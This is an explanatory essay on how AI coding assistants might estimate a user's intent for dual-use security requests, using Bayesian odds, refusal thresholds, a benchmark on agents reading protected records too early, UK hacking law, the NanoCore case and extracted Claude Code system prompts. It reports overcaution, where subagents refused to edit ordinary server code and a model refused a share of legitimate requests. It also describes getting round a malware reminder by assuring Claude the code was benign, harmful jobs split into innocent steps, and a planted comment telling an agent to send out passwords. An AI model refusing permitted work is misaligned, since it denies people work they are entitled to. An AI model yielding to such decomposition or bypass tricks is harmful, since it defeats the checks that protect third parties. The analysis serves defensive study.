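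OpenAI has kept the presumption of good faith. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) takes an example from a section still called "Assume best intentions", in which a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The assistant should write the plan, and would break the guidance if it insisted that the user first justify the company ethically. The article also concedes that the assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or intent, or what will happen to its work afterwards.

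The wording on questions has become more specific. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells the assistant to work out which actions are "sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals" and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no change to this passage. Trying passwords on a login page is a clear example of a sensitive action, because it is useful when the user has permission to test the page but probably criminal otherwise.

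However, the passage seems to be mainly about misunderstood tasks, and the Spec lists harmful instructions as a separate risk. Asking "Do you want the results as a table?" helps an assistant serve an honest user, but it isn't meant for detecting dishonesty. Some questions can serve both purposes, such as asking which server the script should target.

In September 2025 OpenAI also added a principle for agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. An agent should act only within a scope explicitly or implicitly agreed with the user. This protects users from an agent that does more than they wanted, but it doesn't protect other website owners, because the user can't give permission on their behalf.

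### Looking in the wrong order

Looking at the evidence can itself be a violation. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) tested this with agents that do office work such as paying invoices and changing customer records. Each task has two versions. The user's request is almost always the same in both, but a record in the company's systems shows that it is permitted in one and forbidden in the other. The agent has to find that record with ordinary business tools. It passes only if it completes the permitted work and does no harm in the forbidden version, so an agent that refuses everything fails.

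In some tasks, an agent is not allowed to open a confidential record until it has confirmed a condition. For example, a user asks it to pay an invoice to a new recipient. A hasty agent opens the payment policy and the recipient's bank details at the same time, discovers that the recipient failed verification, and refuses to pay. The refusal is correct, but the agent has already read details it had no right to see.

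On the main set of 100 tasks, GPT 6.2 Astra did best of the 11 model configurations, passing 59.8 per cent of the pairs. The models committed 1,115 violations in total. In 78.3 per cent of these, the agent read protected records too early, and in only 9.3 per cent did it make a wrong decision after it had enough evidence. Gemini 4 Neon scored almost as well as Astra. It never made a forbidden payment or disclosure, but it read protected records too early in about a third of the forbidden versions. Astra seldom read records too early, but it refused or put off 31.8 per cent of the legitimate requests. In most of its failures on legitimate work, it had not reached the deciding record.

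Earlier model runs had influenced which tasks went into the main set, so Zhao and Lin wrote another 24 and finalized them before testing four models. On the 12 tasks without protected records, every model succeeded every time. On the other 12, the models committed 54 violations in 144 runs of the forbidden versions, all of them premature readings.

The researchers then added a checklist of about sixty words that named the policy and the conditions to confirm, without revealing whether they were met. Success on these 12 tasks had ranged from 30.6 to 86.1 per cent, depending on the model. With the checklist, it rose to between 97.2 and 100 per cent, and a model read the record prematurely only once. The models could evidently find the facts and apply the rule once they had been told what to check. Without the checklist, they often opened the record before working out that a rule protected it.

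The size of the effect is less certain than it appears from these figures. Across all 24 tasks, only the gain for the weakest model, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Zhao and Lin also did not test a general reminder to check authorisation first. This would be more practical than a specific checklist, because whoever writes a checklist has to know the relevant conditions.

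The company records in these tests were designed to be trustworthy. In a dual-use repository, the user may have written every file, so success on DeputyBench doesn't show that a model would notice a forged scope document. The lesson about order still applies, so in repository B an assistant should read the README and look for evidence of permission before it opens a list of strangers' addresses.

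### Questions that yield evidence

"Is this an authorised test?" is a poor question to ask about repository B, because honest and dishonest users can both answer yes. Of the 1,000 people imagined earlier who send the password request from folders like it, 100 are honest and 900 are not. If they all said yes, the assistant would face the same mixture as before. A user who lies takes on more of the blame, but asking the question doesn't make the account holders any safer.

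A question yields evidence when honest users are more likely than harmful ones to give a satisfactory answer, or when the assistant can check the answer. The assistant could ask which system the script will run against and who owns it. In repository A, the user can name the staging server, and the assistant can look for it in the scope document. The consultant in B could explain which companies hired him and show their instructions. A thief would have to invent a story that fits the files. Some thieves will manage it, and one who fails can start a new session with a better story. Lying is easier when the question suggests an acceptable answer, so open questions are better.

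An offer can also work as a question. If the assistant proposes to restrict the script to the staging server, a tester who needs nothing else loses nothing by accepting. A user who insists that the script must work on any website gives some grounds for suspicion, although a tester with many clients might have a good reason to insist.

Asking also takes up honest users' time, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask. If the action can wait, the agent can finish the harmless parts of the job and leave the question for the morning.

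Pentalpha also asked an attorney for his opinion, but it withheld the fact most likely to lead him to the patent, and it got the answer it wanted. An assistant that has seen the addresses in B would do much the same if it asked only whether the test was authorised and accepted a yes. It should ask about what troubles it, in this case why a test of one login page needs to involve customers of several unrelated companies.

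## How much a piece of context should change the estimate of intent

An assistant that has read the files in repository B, and perhaps asked about them, still has to decide how much each fact should change its estimate of the user's intent. Probability theory gives a way to distinguish facts that should change the estimate a great deal from those that look important but should hardly change it.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

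The calculation starts from the base rate, which is the share of all such requests that are harmful, whatever their context. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask for the password script mean harm, so the odds of harmful intent are 1 to 99. This figure and those below about the two repositories are invented.

A likelihood ratio is how many times more often a piece of evidence occurs in harmful cases than in honest ones. Bayes' rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) applies to evidence in court, combines it with the starting odds:

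new odds = likelihood ratio × old odds

Repository B holds customer data from several unrelated companies. Suppose such data appears in 40 per cent of harmful projects and 1 per cent of honest ones. The likelihood ratio is then 40, which raises the odds that the project is harmful from 1:99 to 40:99. This is a probability of 40/139, or about 29 per cent.

The README in B also claims authorisation. If 60 per cent of harmful projects and 50 per cent of honest ones contain such a claim, its likelihood ratio is only 1.2. The odds become 48 to 99, a probability of about 33 per cent.

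The same result is easier to see with people. Of 20,000 who send the request, 200 are harmful and 19,800 are honest. Other companies' data appears in the folders of 80 harmful users and 198 honest ones. Of these, 48 harmful users and 99 honest ones also claim authorisation. So even in a folder that looks as bad as B, two users in three are honest. (The earlier example, in which 900 of 1,000 such users were harmful, would need a base rate of about 16 per cent.)

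People often ignore the base rate. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a defendant's blood matches blood from a crime scene, and 5 per cent of unconnected people would match by chance. If the other evidence made it only 1 per cent likely that the blood was his, the match raises that to about 17 per cent, not the 95 per cent one might assume.

Another mistake is to consider how common a sign is among criminals without considering how common it is among honest people. Campbell and colleagues studied requests from legitimate defenders and found that models refused those containing words like "exploit" and "payload" 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests without them.

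A likelihood ratio also depends on which honest people are used for comparison. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tests programs that detect AI agents under an attacker's control. One detector, set to catch about 80 per cent of attacks, flagged 11.8 per cent of ordinary runs but 38.7 per cent of harmless runs chosen because they were hard to tell from attacks. Its alerts have a likelihood ratio of about 7 against the ordinary runs and about 2 against the difficult ones. Customer data from several companies may be rare in honest software projects generally but common among consultants who investigate leaks. If the assistant knows that the user is such a consultant, the ratio of 40 is far too high.

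### Claims that cost nothing to make

A claim of authorisation may once have been better evidence. If at first 50 per cent of honest users and 10 per cent of harmful ones made it, its likelihood ratio would be 0.2, and it would reduce the estimate for B from 29 per cent to about 7. Suppose users then discover that the assistant helps people who type "authorised test", and soon 75 per cent of honest users and 90 per cent of harmful ones type it. The ratio is now 1.2, so the claim no longer lowers the estimate.

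Something similar happened to cover letters on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some workers a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job advertisement at a click. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied about five million letters from before and after the launch. Previously, employers were more likely to contact applicants whose letters were well tailored. After the launch, that correlation fell by 52 per cent. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which were which.

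Employers relied more on workers' records on the site. Cui and colleagues point out that this may favour established workers over newcomers. An assistant that trusted long project histories instead of claims would similarly disadvantage a consultant whose repository was a day old.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) uses a model to show why a decision-maker should give manipulable data less weight than the data justifies. People in the model differ in how readily they manipulate the data, but all of them do it more when the data gets more weight. In one illustration, a naive decision-maker starts with a weight of 1. People respond by manipulating the data, which makes it less informative, and she keeps adjusting the weight until it matches what the data then justifies, 0.7. She would do better to commit to a lower weight, say 0.6. People would then manipulate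 the data less, and it would justify a weight of 0.75, but she would have to keep the weight at 0.6 to prevent the manipulation from increasing again.

Developers therefore have a reason to train an assistant to give claims of authorisation slightly less weight than their record so far justifies. This applies only if users change their behaviour in response to the assistant's rule, which is more likely with a widely used model than with a small company's internal tool.

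A signal can remain informative even when everyone knows that it brings a reward. Frankel and Kartik cite a condition that goes back to Michael Spence: the signal can still separate people if those the decision-maker wants to favour can send a stronger one more easily than the others can. Sending it doesn't have to be a burden for honest people. *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) explains that the potential losses from cheating keep signals honest. The firm in repository A needs a signed scope document for its own protection, so showing it to the assistant takes almost no extra effort, whereas a thief has to forge or steal one.

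Anyone with bad intentions can use a language model to forge a plausible document in a minute. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) argues that any context a system infers from the user's own text is easy to fabricate, and proposes relying on credentials that someone else has verified. A scope document is much better evidence if the assistant can confirm it with the client than if the assistant can only read it.

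*Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) shows mathematically that revealing part of a rule can make decisions more accurate, because it may tell qualified people enough to pass without telling unqualified people enough to do the same. Developers may therefore have reason to disclose some of the evidence that counts. For example, announcing that a scope document should name the target would help a real tester who had left the document out of the folder. It would also help forgers, so the case for announcing it is stronger when the assistant can check the document.

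### Several statements by the same person

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each piece of evidence adds something to the ones before it. Suppose that a README, a code comment and the user's message all describe an authorised test, and that each statement alone is twice as common in honest projects. Treating them as independent gives a combined ratio of one-eighth and lowers the estimate from 29 per cent to about 5. But the user probably wrote all three. If anyone who writes the first statement will also write the other two, the second and third add nothing, so the combined ratio is one-half and the estimate is about 17 per cent.

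The correct ratio for a second piece of evidence takes the first as given:

P(second, given the first and a harmful user) ÷ P(second, given the first and an honest user)

Courts have convicted people after experts multiplied the probabilities of related facts as if they were independent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Los Angeles prosecutor in the 1960s had a mathematician multiply the frequencies of six features of a couple accused of robbery, including a man with a beard and a man with a moustache. The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted them. The Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict, partly because bearded men often have moustaches too. In England, a paediatrician squared the chance of one cot death to get 1 in 73 million for two in the same family, but the deaths may not have been independent because brothers share genes and a home.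 The mother's murder conviction was eventually overturned.

Double counting can also make an honest user look guilty. If B holds address lists from three companies, an assistant might multiply the odds by 40 three times and become almost certain of a crime. But a consultant investigating a single leak might have all three lists. Once the first list is present, the other two may be almost as likely to appear in an honest user's folder as in the folder of someone planning harm.

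### Evidence that is not there

B has no scope document. Suppose 80 per cent of honest professional tests have one in the folder, and 5 per cent of harmful projects have a forged one. The document is then missing from 95 per cent of harmful projects and 20 per cent of honest ones. Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of nearly 5, so the missing document is fairly strong evidence of harm if the user says he is a professional tester.

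Now suppose the user says that he is testing his own website. People rarely write a scope document for work on their own site, so perhaps 98 per cent of such honest projects lack one, compared with 99 per cent of harmful ones. Its absence should therefore barely change the estimate of intent. Dale Nance, a legal scholar discussed by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a related standard for trials, under which a verdict should rest on all the evidence that one would reasonably expect from a conscientious investigation.

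The assistant must also have looked where the document would be. A firm may keep its contracts on a separate system for confidentiality, so the assistant can't conclude that a contract is missing just because it hasn't seen one.

### When the probability is high enough to refuse

A 33 per cent chance that a user is harmful does not by itself decide whether to help. Let p be that probability, let H be the cost of helping a harmful user and let B be the cost of refusing an honest one. The expected cost of helping is p × H, and the expected cost of refusing is (1 − p) × B. Refusing is better when

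p × H > (1 − p) × B

which rearranges to

p > B ÷ (B + H)

If helping a harmful user is nine times as bad as refusing an honest one, so that H = 9B, the assistant should refuse when the chance that the user is harmful exceeds 1 in 10. For the user of repository B that chance is 33 per cent, so the assistant should refuse him even though he is probably honest.

Legal theorists use the same calculation for verdicts, but there the worse mistake is to convict an innocent person. *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding* (Günther, 2026) derives a threshold of 10/11, about 91 per cent, for a murder conviction if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. A judge should acquit many people whom an assistant would be right to refuse, because being refused a script does much less harm than being imprisoned.

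The threshold is much lower when the harm is more severe. If the user wants a tool that could shut down a hospital's computers, and H is 999 times B, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. The base rate of 1 in 100 is already above that, so the assistant should refuse unless it finds evidence at least ten times as common among honest users as among harmful ones. Anthropic advises declining some tasks even if only one user in a million is harmful. On this formula, that implies the harm is about a million times as bad as refusing an honest user.

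The threshold rises when the help adds little to what the user could do anyway, because H covers only the extra harm that the help makes possible. If anyone can download an equally good password script, and the assistant's version therefore adds only a twentieth of the original harm, H falls from 9B to 0.45B. The threshold then rises to about 69 per cent, so the assistant should now help the user of B. Anthropic's *Attack navigator*, which scores the risk from people who misuse its models, also counts the model's contribution to the harm separately from how dangerous the person is and how much damage results.

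The argument that a user could get the same help elsewhere is easy to abuse. A shopkeeper could use it to excuse selling a crowbar because the shop next door would have sold one. A beginner may also be unable to find a script that an expert could find in minutes, and the user may be a beginner. Anthropic doesn't treat availability as decisive. It wants Claude to hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for making dangerous gases at home, even if the user could find them elsewhere.

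The formula also allows only two choices, full help or refusal. Suppose H is again 9B, and that restricting the script to one server would prevent two-thirds of the harm while causing an honest user a tenth of the loss that a refusal would. The restricted script has the smallest expected loss when the probability of malicious intent is between about 2 and 23 per cent. Below that range the assistant should help fully, and above it the assistant should refuse. If thieves could easily remove the restriction, the range would shrink or disappear.

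Moving a model's refusal threshold changes how readily it refuses, but does not help it tell harmful users from honest ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) measures the threshold separately from the ability to tell them apart, using the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refuses. Attaching a blank picture can move the threshold, although the picture contains no evidence about anyone's intent. *RISA* (2026), which tests a method for correcting refusals, reports the usual trade-off, in which a higher threshold can slightly reduce mistaken refusals but can also let more harmful requests through.

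*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) offers evidence that models estimate intent rather than only react to words. It finds a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to how benign or hostile the user seems. A request's position along this direction predicted whether the model would refuse. When the researchers pushed the activity towards "benign", the model refused less often, whereas random changes of the same size and changes to the user's apparent gender had no such effect. Refusals levelled off before reaching zero, so the model's impression of the user was not the only influence. The model could also have been weighing the severity of the possible harm, or it could have learned to refuse certain topics.

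### One answer for everyone who asks

An assistant that sees only text and files can't tell the consultant in B from a thief with an identical folder, so it must treat them alike. Anthropic therefore describes Claude's decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices".

With the invented figures, the policy for B covers 147 people. Helping them all does 48 × H in harm, and refusing them all loses 99 × B in benefit. If H is 9B, the harm from helping is 432B, more than four times the benefit lost by refusing. This is the same calculation as before, but it makes clear that the 33 per cent is a share of the group and doesn't describe any one person's character.

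Helping a random share of the people who make a request would not be a good compromise. If the assistant granted one request in five, a thief who tried ten times in separate sessions would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding, while an honest user who asked only once would usually get nothing. Thinking about policies also helps when a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces, because the assistant can consider what people could do if it routinely supplied such pieces.

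The consultant may object that he is being refused because of what other people do. Philosophers of law discuss a similar case, in which 1,000 people watch a rodeo and only 499 have paid. Any given spectator probably got in without paying, yet most people think the organisers shouldn't win a lawsuit against one of them on that figure alone. The objection is weaker against an assistant, which withholds a service without finding anyone liable. It still has some force, because the consultant has done nothing wrong and loses time. The assistant can at least tell him what evidence would change its answer. Anthropic also wants Claude to acknowledge that the user is probably not malicious when it declines a request that is almost always benign.

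### When nobody knows the base rate

All of this depends on numbers that nobody has, and published cases of misuse do not supply them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel, not typical ones. Figures from related work show only how low a base rate can be. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites a count by Yang and colleagues at a security operations centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these alerts, 0.01 per cent were true attacks and 49 per cent were correct matches on activity that had a legitimate business reason. The share of people who write to an assistant with harmful intent may be higher or lower than 0.01 per cent.

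*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting results across a plausible range of base rates. Its example is a defence that stops 90 per cent of attacks and wrongly interrupts 1 per cent of honest interactions. Nearly half of the defence's interventions are correct when 1 per cent of interactions are attacks, but fewer than one in a hundred are correct when only 0.01 per cent of interactions are attacks.

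The next table does the same for repository B, with a combined likelihood ratio of 48 and the three thresholds worked out above. The last column covers the hypothetical case where the same evidence surrounds a request for the hospital tool.

| Harmful share of all who send the request | Estimate for B | Help adds little (threshold 69%) | H = 9B (threshold 10%) | Severe harm (threshold 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
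| 0.01% | 0.5% | Help | Help | Refuse |
| 0.1% | 4.6% | Help | Help | Refuse |
| 1% | 33% | Help | Refuse | Refuse |
| 10% | 84% | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

For the severe harm, the answer is the same in every row, so the assistant can refuse without knowing the base rate. For the ordinary password script with H = 9B, the answer changes when about 1 user in 433 is harmful. A developer doesn't need to know the exact share of harmful users, only whether it is above or below that figure. This is easier to judge, though it may still be hard for password scripts.

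The base rate doesn't change which evidence is stronger. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for false citations, notes that a change in the base rate changes how many alarms are correct, but not which detector is better. Likewise, an assistant should treat other companies' customer data as much stronger evidence than a claim of authorisation, whether harmful users are common or rare.

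The likelihood ratios are also guesses, and they matter as much. If other companies' data appeared in 4 per cent of honest projects instead of 1 per cent, the estimate for B at a base rate of 1 per cent would fall from 33 per cent to 11 per cent, barely above the threshold for H = 9B. The share of honest projects containing such data would be easier to find than the share of criminals among users, because researchers can openly examine honest projects and count how many contain it.

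## What a repository shows about its owner's purpose

The customer data in repository B was much stronger evidence than the words "authorised test". An assistant can judge any other item in a project the same way, by considering how often an honest owner would have it and how easily a dishonest one could fake it.

People often have honest reasons for keeping alarming files. Analysts collect malware, which is software written to damage, spy on or take over computers. Security courses teach students to break into practice machines, and AI safety researchers write harmful requests to test whether models refuse them. The person using a repository may also have only just downloaded it, so its contents are better evidence about the people who wrote it than about that person.

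### What the code does

A program's function is the hardest thing to fake, because a program that steals passwords needs code that steals them, whatever its owner calls it. The strongest evidence of a harmful purpose is a feature that only a harmful user needs. Remote-support software and spyware both show one person's screen to another, but only spyware needs to hide from the person at the keyboard. Code that secretly switches on a webcam is therefore much stronger evidence of harmful intent than code that controls a computer remotely.

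A repository containing a secret webcam recorder may belong to a malware analyst who is studying someone else's program. The analyst's requests can help distinguish him from the program's author. He will usually want to know how the recorder works or how to detect it, and will seldom need it to run on more machines. But security testers authorised to attack a client's systems sometimes need a tool that gets past antivirus software, because the client is paying them to test those defences.

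An owner can't easily fake what a program does, but he can hide it by making the code unreadable, having it download the harmful part later, or showing the assistant only a harmless-looking piece. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a study of how to approve coding agents' commands, warns that scripts and compiled programs may do more than their names suggest.

An assistant may also receive a harmful job as a series of ordinary technical steps. In *When Harmful Intent Dissolves into Technical Detail*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026) assembled about 2,200 requests that would produce something harmful but never mention a harmful aim, and tested nine AI agents on them. The agents' performance varied widely between areas of cybersecurity. Checking each step caught clearly more harmful cases than relying on the agent to refuse the initial request, though it still missed some. Having the model imagine the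 steps and their likely consequences beforehand gave part of that improvement without running anything.

The requests were harmful by design, so these results don't show how much legitimate work the same checks would stop. Xu and colleagues also used a panel of language models to confirm that each request would create a harmful capability. That confirms what the code would do but not why someone wants it, and an authorised attacker might have a good reason to request some of the same code.

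### What the code is aimed at

The target address in an attack script often reveals more about the owner's purpose than the code does. A practice site's address suggests the owner is a student, while a list of ten thousand shops' login pages suggests a thief. However, researchers who scan the internet to count servers with a known flaw also keep long lists of strangers' machines.

A harmless target is weak evidence because the user can easily replace it once the assistant has finished. For this reason, *SkillShield* (2026), which proposes written security guidance for coding agents, warns against swapping a malicious address for a harmless one. It recommends that an agent either refuse a request entirely or carry it out normally. This is good advice for clearly harmful requests, but when the assistant is only unsure, it rules out the restricted script described earlier.

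A user may be allowed into one part of a company's system and not another, so the right company name does not by itself show permission. *Computer Misuse Act*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes an employee who was allowed to open certain client accounts but opened others and passed the details to people who forged credit cards. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made clear that such an employee is guilty of unauthorised access only if the employer had clearly defined the limits of her authority. A good scope document defines those limits.

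### History, authorship and licence

A project's history can reveal what its owner has removed. An earlier version may contain a victim's address, or a message to customers that the owner later decided against. The history can also show when the latest change doesn't fit the earlier work. Suppose a remote-support program has ten years of ordinary changes, and yesterday somebody removed the icon that shows people they are being watched. The removal is better evidence of that person's intent than the ten years of work by the original developers.

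A repository's long history is easy to copy or fake. Anyone can copy a respected open-source project with its entire history, and Git, the program that keeps most such histories, lets users choose the name and date on a change. An assistant with web access can compare the copy with the public original and focus on the differences.

A short commit history may be innocent. Companies that publish an internal tool often delete its history first, in case an old version contains a password. The published repository then begins with a single large commit, which looks much like a stolen copy. Some honest security researchers also publish under pseudonyms, so an assistant should give little weight to the lack of a real name.

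The licence, which sets out what other people may do with the code, is even weaker evidence of the owner's purpose. A thief can paste in a standard licence or add "for educational use only", and student exercises often have no licence. Removing the original developers' names and licence is a better reason for suspicion, but mainly of copying someone's work without credit.

### Names, documents and strangers' text

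File names are easy to change, and a suspicious name can even be a sign of honest work. An analyst with 500 malware samples labels the password stealers "stealer" so that he can find them again. A criminal who wants an assistant's help has good reason to rename his password stealer "backup helper".

In *Regression*, a Hacker News discussion of Claude Code's malware checks, one programmer joked that the assistant might look for a folder called "my-big-evil-virus-trojan-malware-worm". Another replied that Windows really does delete such files from flash drives.

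Instructions for using a program are better evidence of its purpose than a statement of what it is for. An owner can easily write "For authorised testing only" to impress an assistant, but he would write a page on keeping victims from noticing the program for his customers. AI safety research can look just as bad, though. A folder of requests for bomb recipes, with instructions to keep rewording them until the model complies, may be an ordinary test of the model's safeguards.

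The user may not have written any of the text in a repository. Projects contain downloaded libraries, bug reports from the public and pages copied from the web. *Shall We Approve?* assumes that the user is harmless but that untrusted content in project files may redirect the agent. An instruction in a comment to send all passwords to a certain address could be an attack on the user, who has probably never seen it, and the assistant would then be wrong to suspect the user of planning it.

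Reassuring text from strangers is also weak evidence of the user's intent. A note in a downloaded library that "the owner has approved all tests" is no evidence that this user has this owner's permission. Text is stronger evidence when something connects it to the user, such as a change the user signed or a message in which they refer to it.

### Data in the folder

Stolen data in a repository is usually informative about the owner's purpose, because people rarely add it to make a good impression. If the owner says it is test data, the assistant can partly check that claim. Developers who invent customers tend to use obviously false names and the card numbers that payment companies publish for testing. Thousands of plausible email addresses at real domains are harder to explain as test data.

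Honest people sometimes hold stolen data. A company that warns people when their passwords leak must have the leaked passwords, and an analyst who studies a criminal's server may find victims' files on it. The assistant should consider whether the data fits the stated job and whether the job needs all of it. A consultant tracing a leak needs the leaked addresses but has no obvious need to try them on a bank's login page.

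A folder without stolen data is only slightly reassuring, because the user can move the data elsewhere before starting the assistant and run the finished script on it afterwards.

### Britain's law on hacking tools

Some projects contain evidence of who will receive them, such as a price list, a draft advertisement or code that checks whether a customer has paid. British prosecutors consider this kind of evidence under section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act, which Parliament added in 2006 to deal with the market in hacking tools.

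The section, which the government's legislation website publishes under *Computer misuse offences*, covers any "article", including programs and data. It is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used to break into computers, impair them or cause serious damage through them. Supplying one in the belief that it is likely to be used this way is also an offence. Obtaining one is an offence if the person intends to use it for such a crime or intends it to be supplied for one. The maximum sentence is two years.

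A programmer who writes a password script and keeps it to herself is guilty only if she intends a crime, but if she gives it to someone else, she is guilty even if she only believes a crime is likely.

Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reported that many people in the security industry worried the section would cover their own tools. The Crown Prosecution Service gives them some protection in its guidance, which tells prosecutors that possessing a tool is not an offence by itself, and that a supplier who merely suspects misuse does not "believe" it likely. The Act doesn't define "likely", so prosecutors should look at what the tool can do and how much thought the supplier gave to who would use it, such as whether they sent it to a closed, vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly.

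A closed customer list is reassuring only if the people running it are trying to keep criminals out, because criminals also vet their customers to avoid the police.

Prosecutors should then ask five questions about the tool:

- Did somebody develop it "primarily, deliberately and for the sole purpose" of committing an offence under the Act?
- Is it available on a wide commercial scale and sold through legitimate channels?
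- Do people widely use it for legitimate purposes?
- Does it have a substantial number of installations?
- How does its use in the offence compare with its original purpose?

The first question is muddled, because a tool made primarily for crime may have other purposes and so not be made solely for crime. The next three are mostly about commercial success and popularity, which are hard to fake but every new tool lacks. According to the Computer Crime Research Center, Richard Clayton, a computer scientist at Cambridge, objected that asking whether a program is for sale ignores software that is free.

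Readers of *Hacking tool guidance finally appears*, a post on the Cambridge security blog Light Blue Touchpaper, found other gaps in the guidance. One asked whether a British website that hosted BackTrack, a free collection of security-testing tools, would break the law. Another complained that the guidance had nothing useful on data with both honest and criminal uses, such as marketing lists. After prosecutors updated the guidance, the CyberUp Campaign complained in *Updated prosecutorial guidance 'does not provide certainty'* (2020) that it still left people unsure of their position.

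These questions would help an assistant with a well-known tool, because the assistant could look up who uses it. They would not help it distinguish repository A from repository B, because the script in each is new and nobody has installed it or sells it.

### NanoCore and the forum where it was sold

Taylor Huddleston, a programmer from Arkansas, wrote and sold NanoCore, a program for controlling a computer remotely. He described it as a remote administration tool, or RAT. American prosecutors thought he had intended it as a remote access Trojan, also abbreviated RAT, which takes over a computer without its owner's consent. They charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting computer intrusions.

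Huddleston had advertised NanoCore on HackForums, a site popular with unskilled hackers who wanted easy-to-use tools. In his defence, he pointed out that criminals also misuse TeamViewer and VNC, two ordinary remote-control programs, and that the FBI had not raided the companies behind them. Allison Nixon, a researcher who had studied the forum, responded to this comparison in Krebs on Security (2017), a cybercrime news site. She said honest users had good reason to avoid remote-access tools from HackForums, because some authors had secretly taken over their customers' machines. Blackshades' author had built a back door into the program to do this.

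Her answer helps explain why the place of sale matters. If honest system administrators avoid a forum, a larger share of the remaining buyers will be criminals, and a seller who knows the forum will know this. Nixon also thought Huddleston could not have earned nearly as much on a site with fewer criminals. The judge in *Lauria* would probably have called those extra earnings a stake in the crime.

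The best evidence in Huddleston's favour was that he had revoked the licences of customers who boasted online of using NanoCore illegally. He did this through Net Seal, another of his products, which stopped people from using software they had not paid for. Nixon was unimpressed because Net Seal was also a payment system, so blocking pirates and customers who cancelled their payments protected the seller's income. A seller also loses little by revoking a licence once the customer has paid. The revocations show that Huddleston objected to some misuse, or wanted to appear to, but they also show that he knew about it.

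Net Seal also connected Huddleston to the plainer case of Zachary Shames, a college student who used it to distribute Limitless, a program that secretly records what people type. According to the indictment, Shames made at least 1,000 payments to Huddleston, and more than 3,000 people used Limitless to break into over 16,000 computers. Prosecutors also relied on group chats that they had not yet made public. Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, did not read the charges as making it illegal to sell a RAT. He thought the case would depend on its facts.

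Huddleston pleaded guilty in July 2017, and a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, he admitted that he intended people to use his products maliciously. Because of the plea, no jury had to decide how much the forum would have proved without the chats and payments.

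An assistant asked to repair NanoCore would have seen only some of this evidence. The code would have shown that a user could steal passwords and secretly switch on a victim's webcam, a good reason for suspicion. The folder might also have contained a draft advertisement to post on HackForums. But the assistant would probably not have seen the chats, and Net Seal's code might have looked like ordinary protection against piracy.

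### What Anthropic told Claude Code to look for

A coding assistant works under a system prompt, a set of instructions that its developer places before the user's messages. Several users have extracted and published Claude Code's system prompts, which show how Anthropic changed its approach to suspicious projects.

*Unminified prompts and tool definitions for Claude Code*, published by the developer transitive-bullshit, contains the prompt from version 0.2.9, an early test release. In it, Anthropic told the assistant to consider the code's purpose, based on the file names and folder structure, before starting work. If the code seemed malicious, the assistant had to refuse to work on it or answer questions about it, even if the user only wanted an explanation. It also had to refuse to write or explain code that might be used maliciously, even if the user said it was for education.

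That rule relied on evidence that a criminal can change in seconds. An assistant following it would refuse an analyst who labelled his samples accurately and asked what one of them did, while a thief with bland file names would have a better chance of getting help.

By mid-2025, according to *Claude Code system prompt*, a copy published by iainlane, Anthropic limited the assistant to "defensive security tasks" but expressly allowed security analysis and explanations of software flaws. This rule was better for the analyst but still poor for the firm in repository A, which attacks its clients' systems with their permission.

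*Claude Code System Prompt* (captured 9 December 2025) has a rule that fits the firm better. The assistant should help with authorised security testing, defence, education and "capture the flag" contests, in which players break into practice systems. It should refuse to help with destructive techniques, attacks on many targets, or evading detection for malicious purposes. For dual-use security tools, including those that test passwords, Anthropic required "clear authorization context", such as a penetration test, a contest, security research or defensive use.

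The password script is this kind of tool, and A's scope document is the kind of context the rule requires. The rule is less helpful with B, because it doesn't specify what makes the context clear or whether the words "authorised test" are enough. Two of the examples, research and defence, are also purposes that don't establish permission, since a person can research the security of a bank's website without the bank's agreement.

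Anthropic kept an instruction on authorised security testing until at least version 2.1.114 (17 April 2026). Piebald's *claude code system prompts* (2026) lists that version piece by piece.

### The reminder attached to every file

Claude Code also received shorter instructions as it worked. Each time the assistant opened a file, the program attached a reminder to consider whether the file was malware. The assistant could analyse malware and explain its behaviour, but according to the reminder it "MUST refuse to improve or augment the code".

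In April 2026 a user complained about this reminder in issue 49363 on Claude Code's GitHub page. The user had divided work on an ordinary server project among five separate AI agents, called subagents, and three of them refused to edit the code.

The cause was probably the phrase "the code". Anthropic presumably meant only malicious code, but read literally, the sentence prohibited changes to any file the assistant had just opened, including harmless ones. Some subagents seem to have read it literally, while others seem to have guessed what Anthropic meant.

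A second user described the same failure on Hacker News. This user's agents ran on Anthropic's servers, where each one examined a file, concluded that it was not malware, decided that it still wasn't allowed to write any code, and stopped. The user paid for every failed session. A third user got round the problem by telling Claude that the code wasn't malware. Claude agreed and stopped checking those files, but a criminal could try the same workaround.

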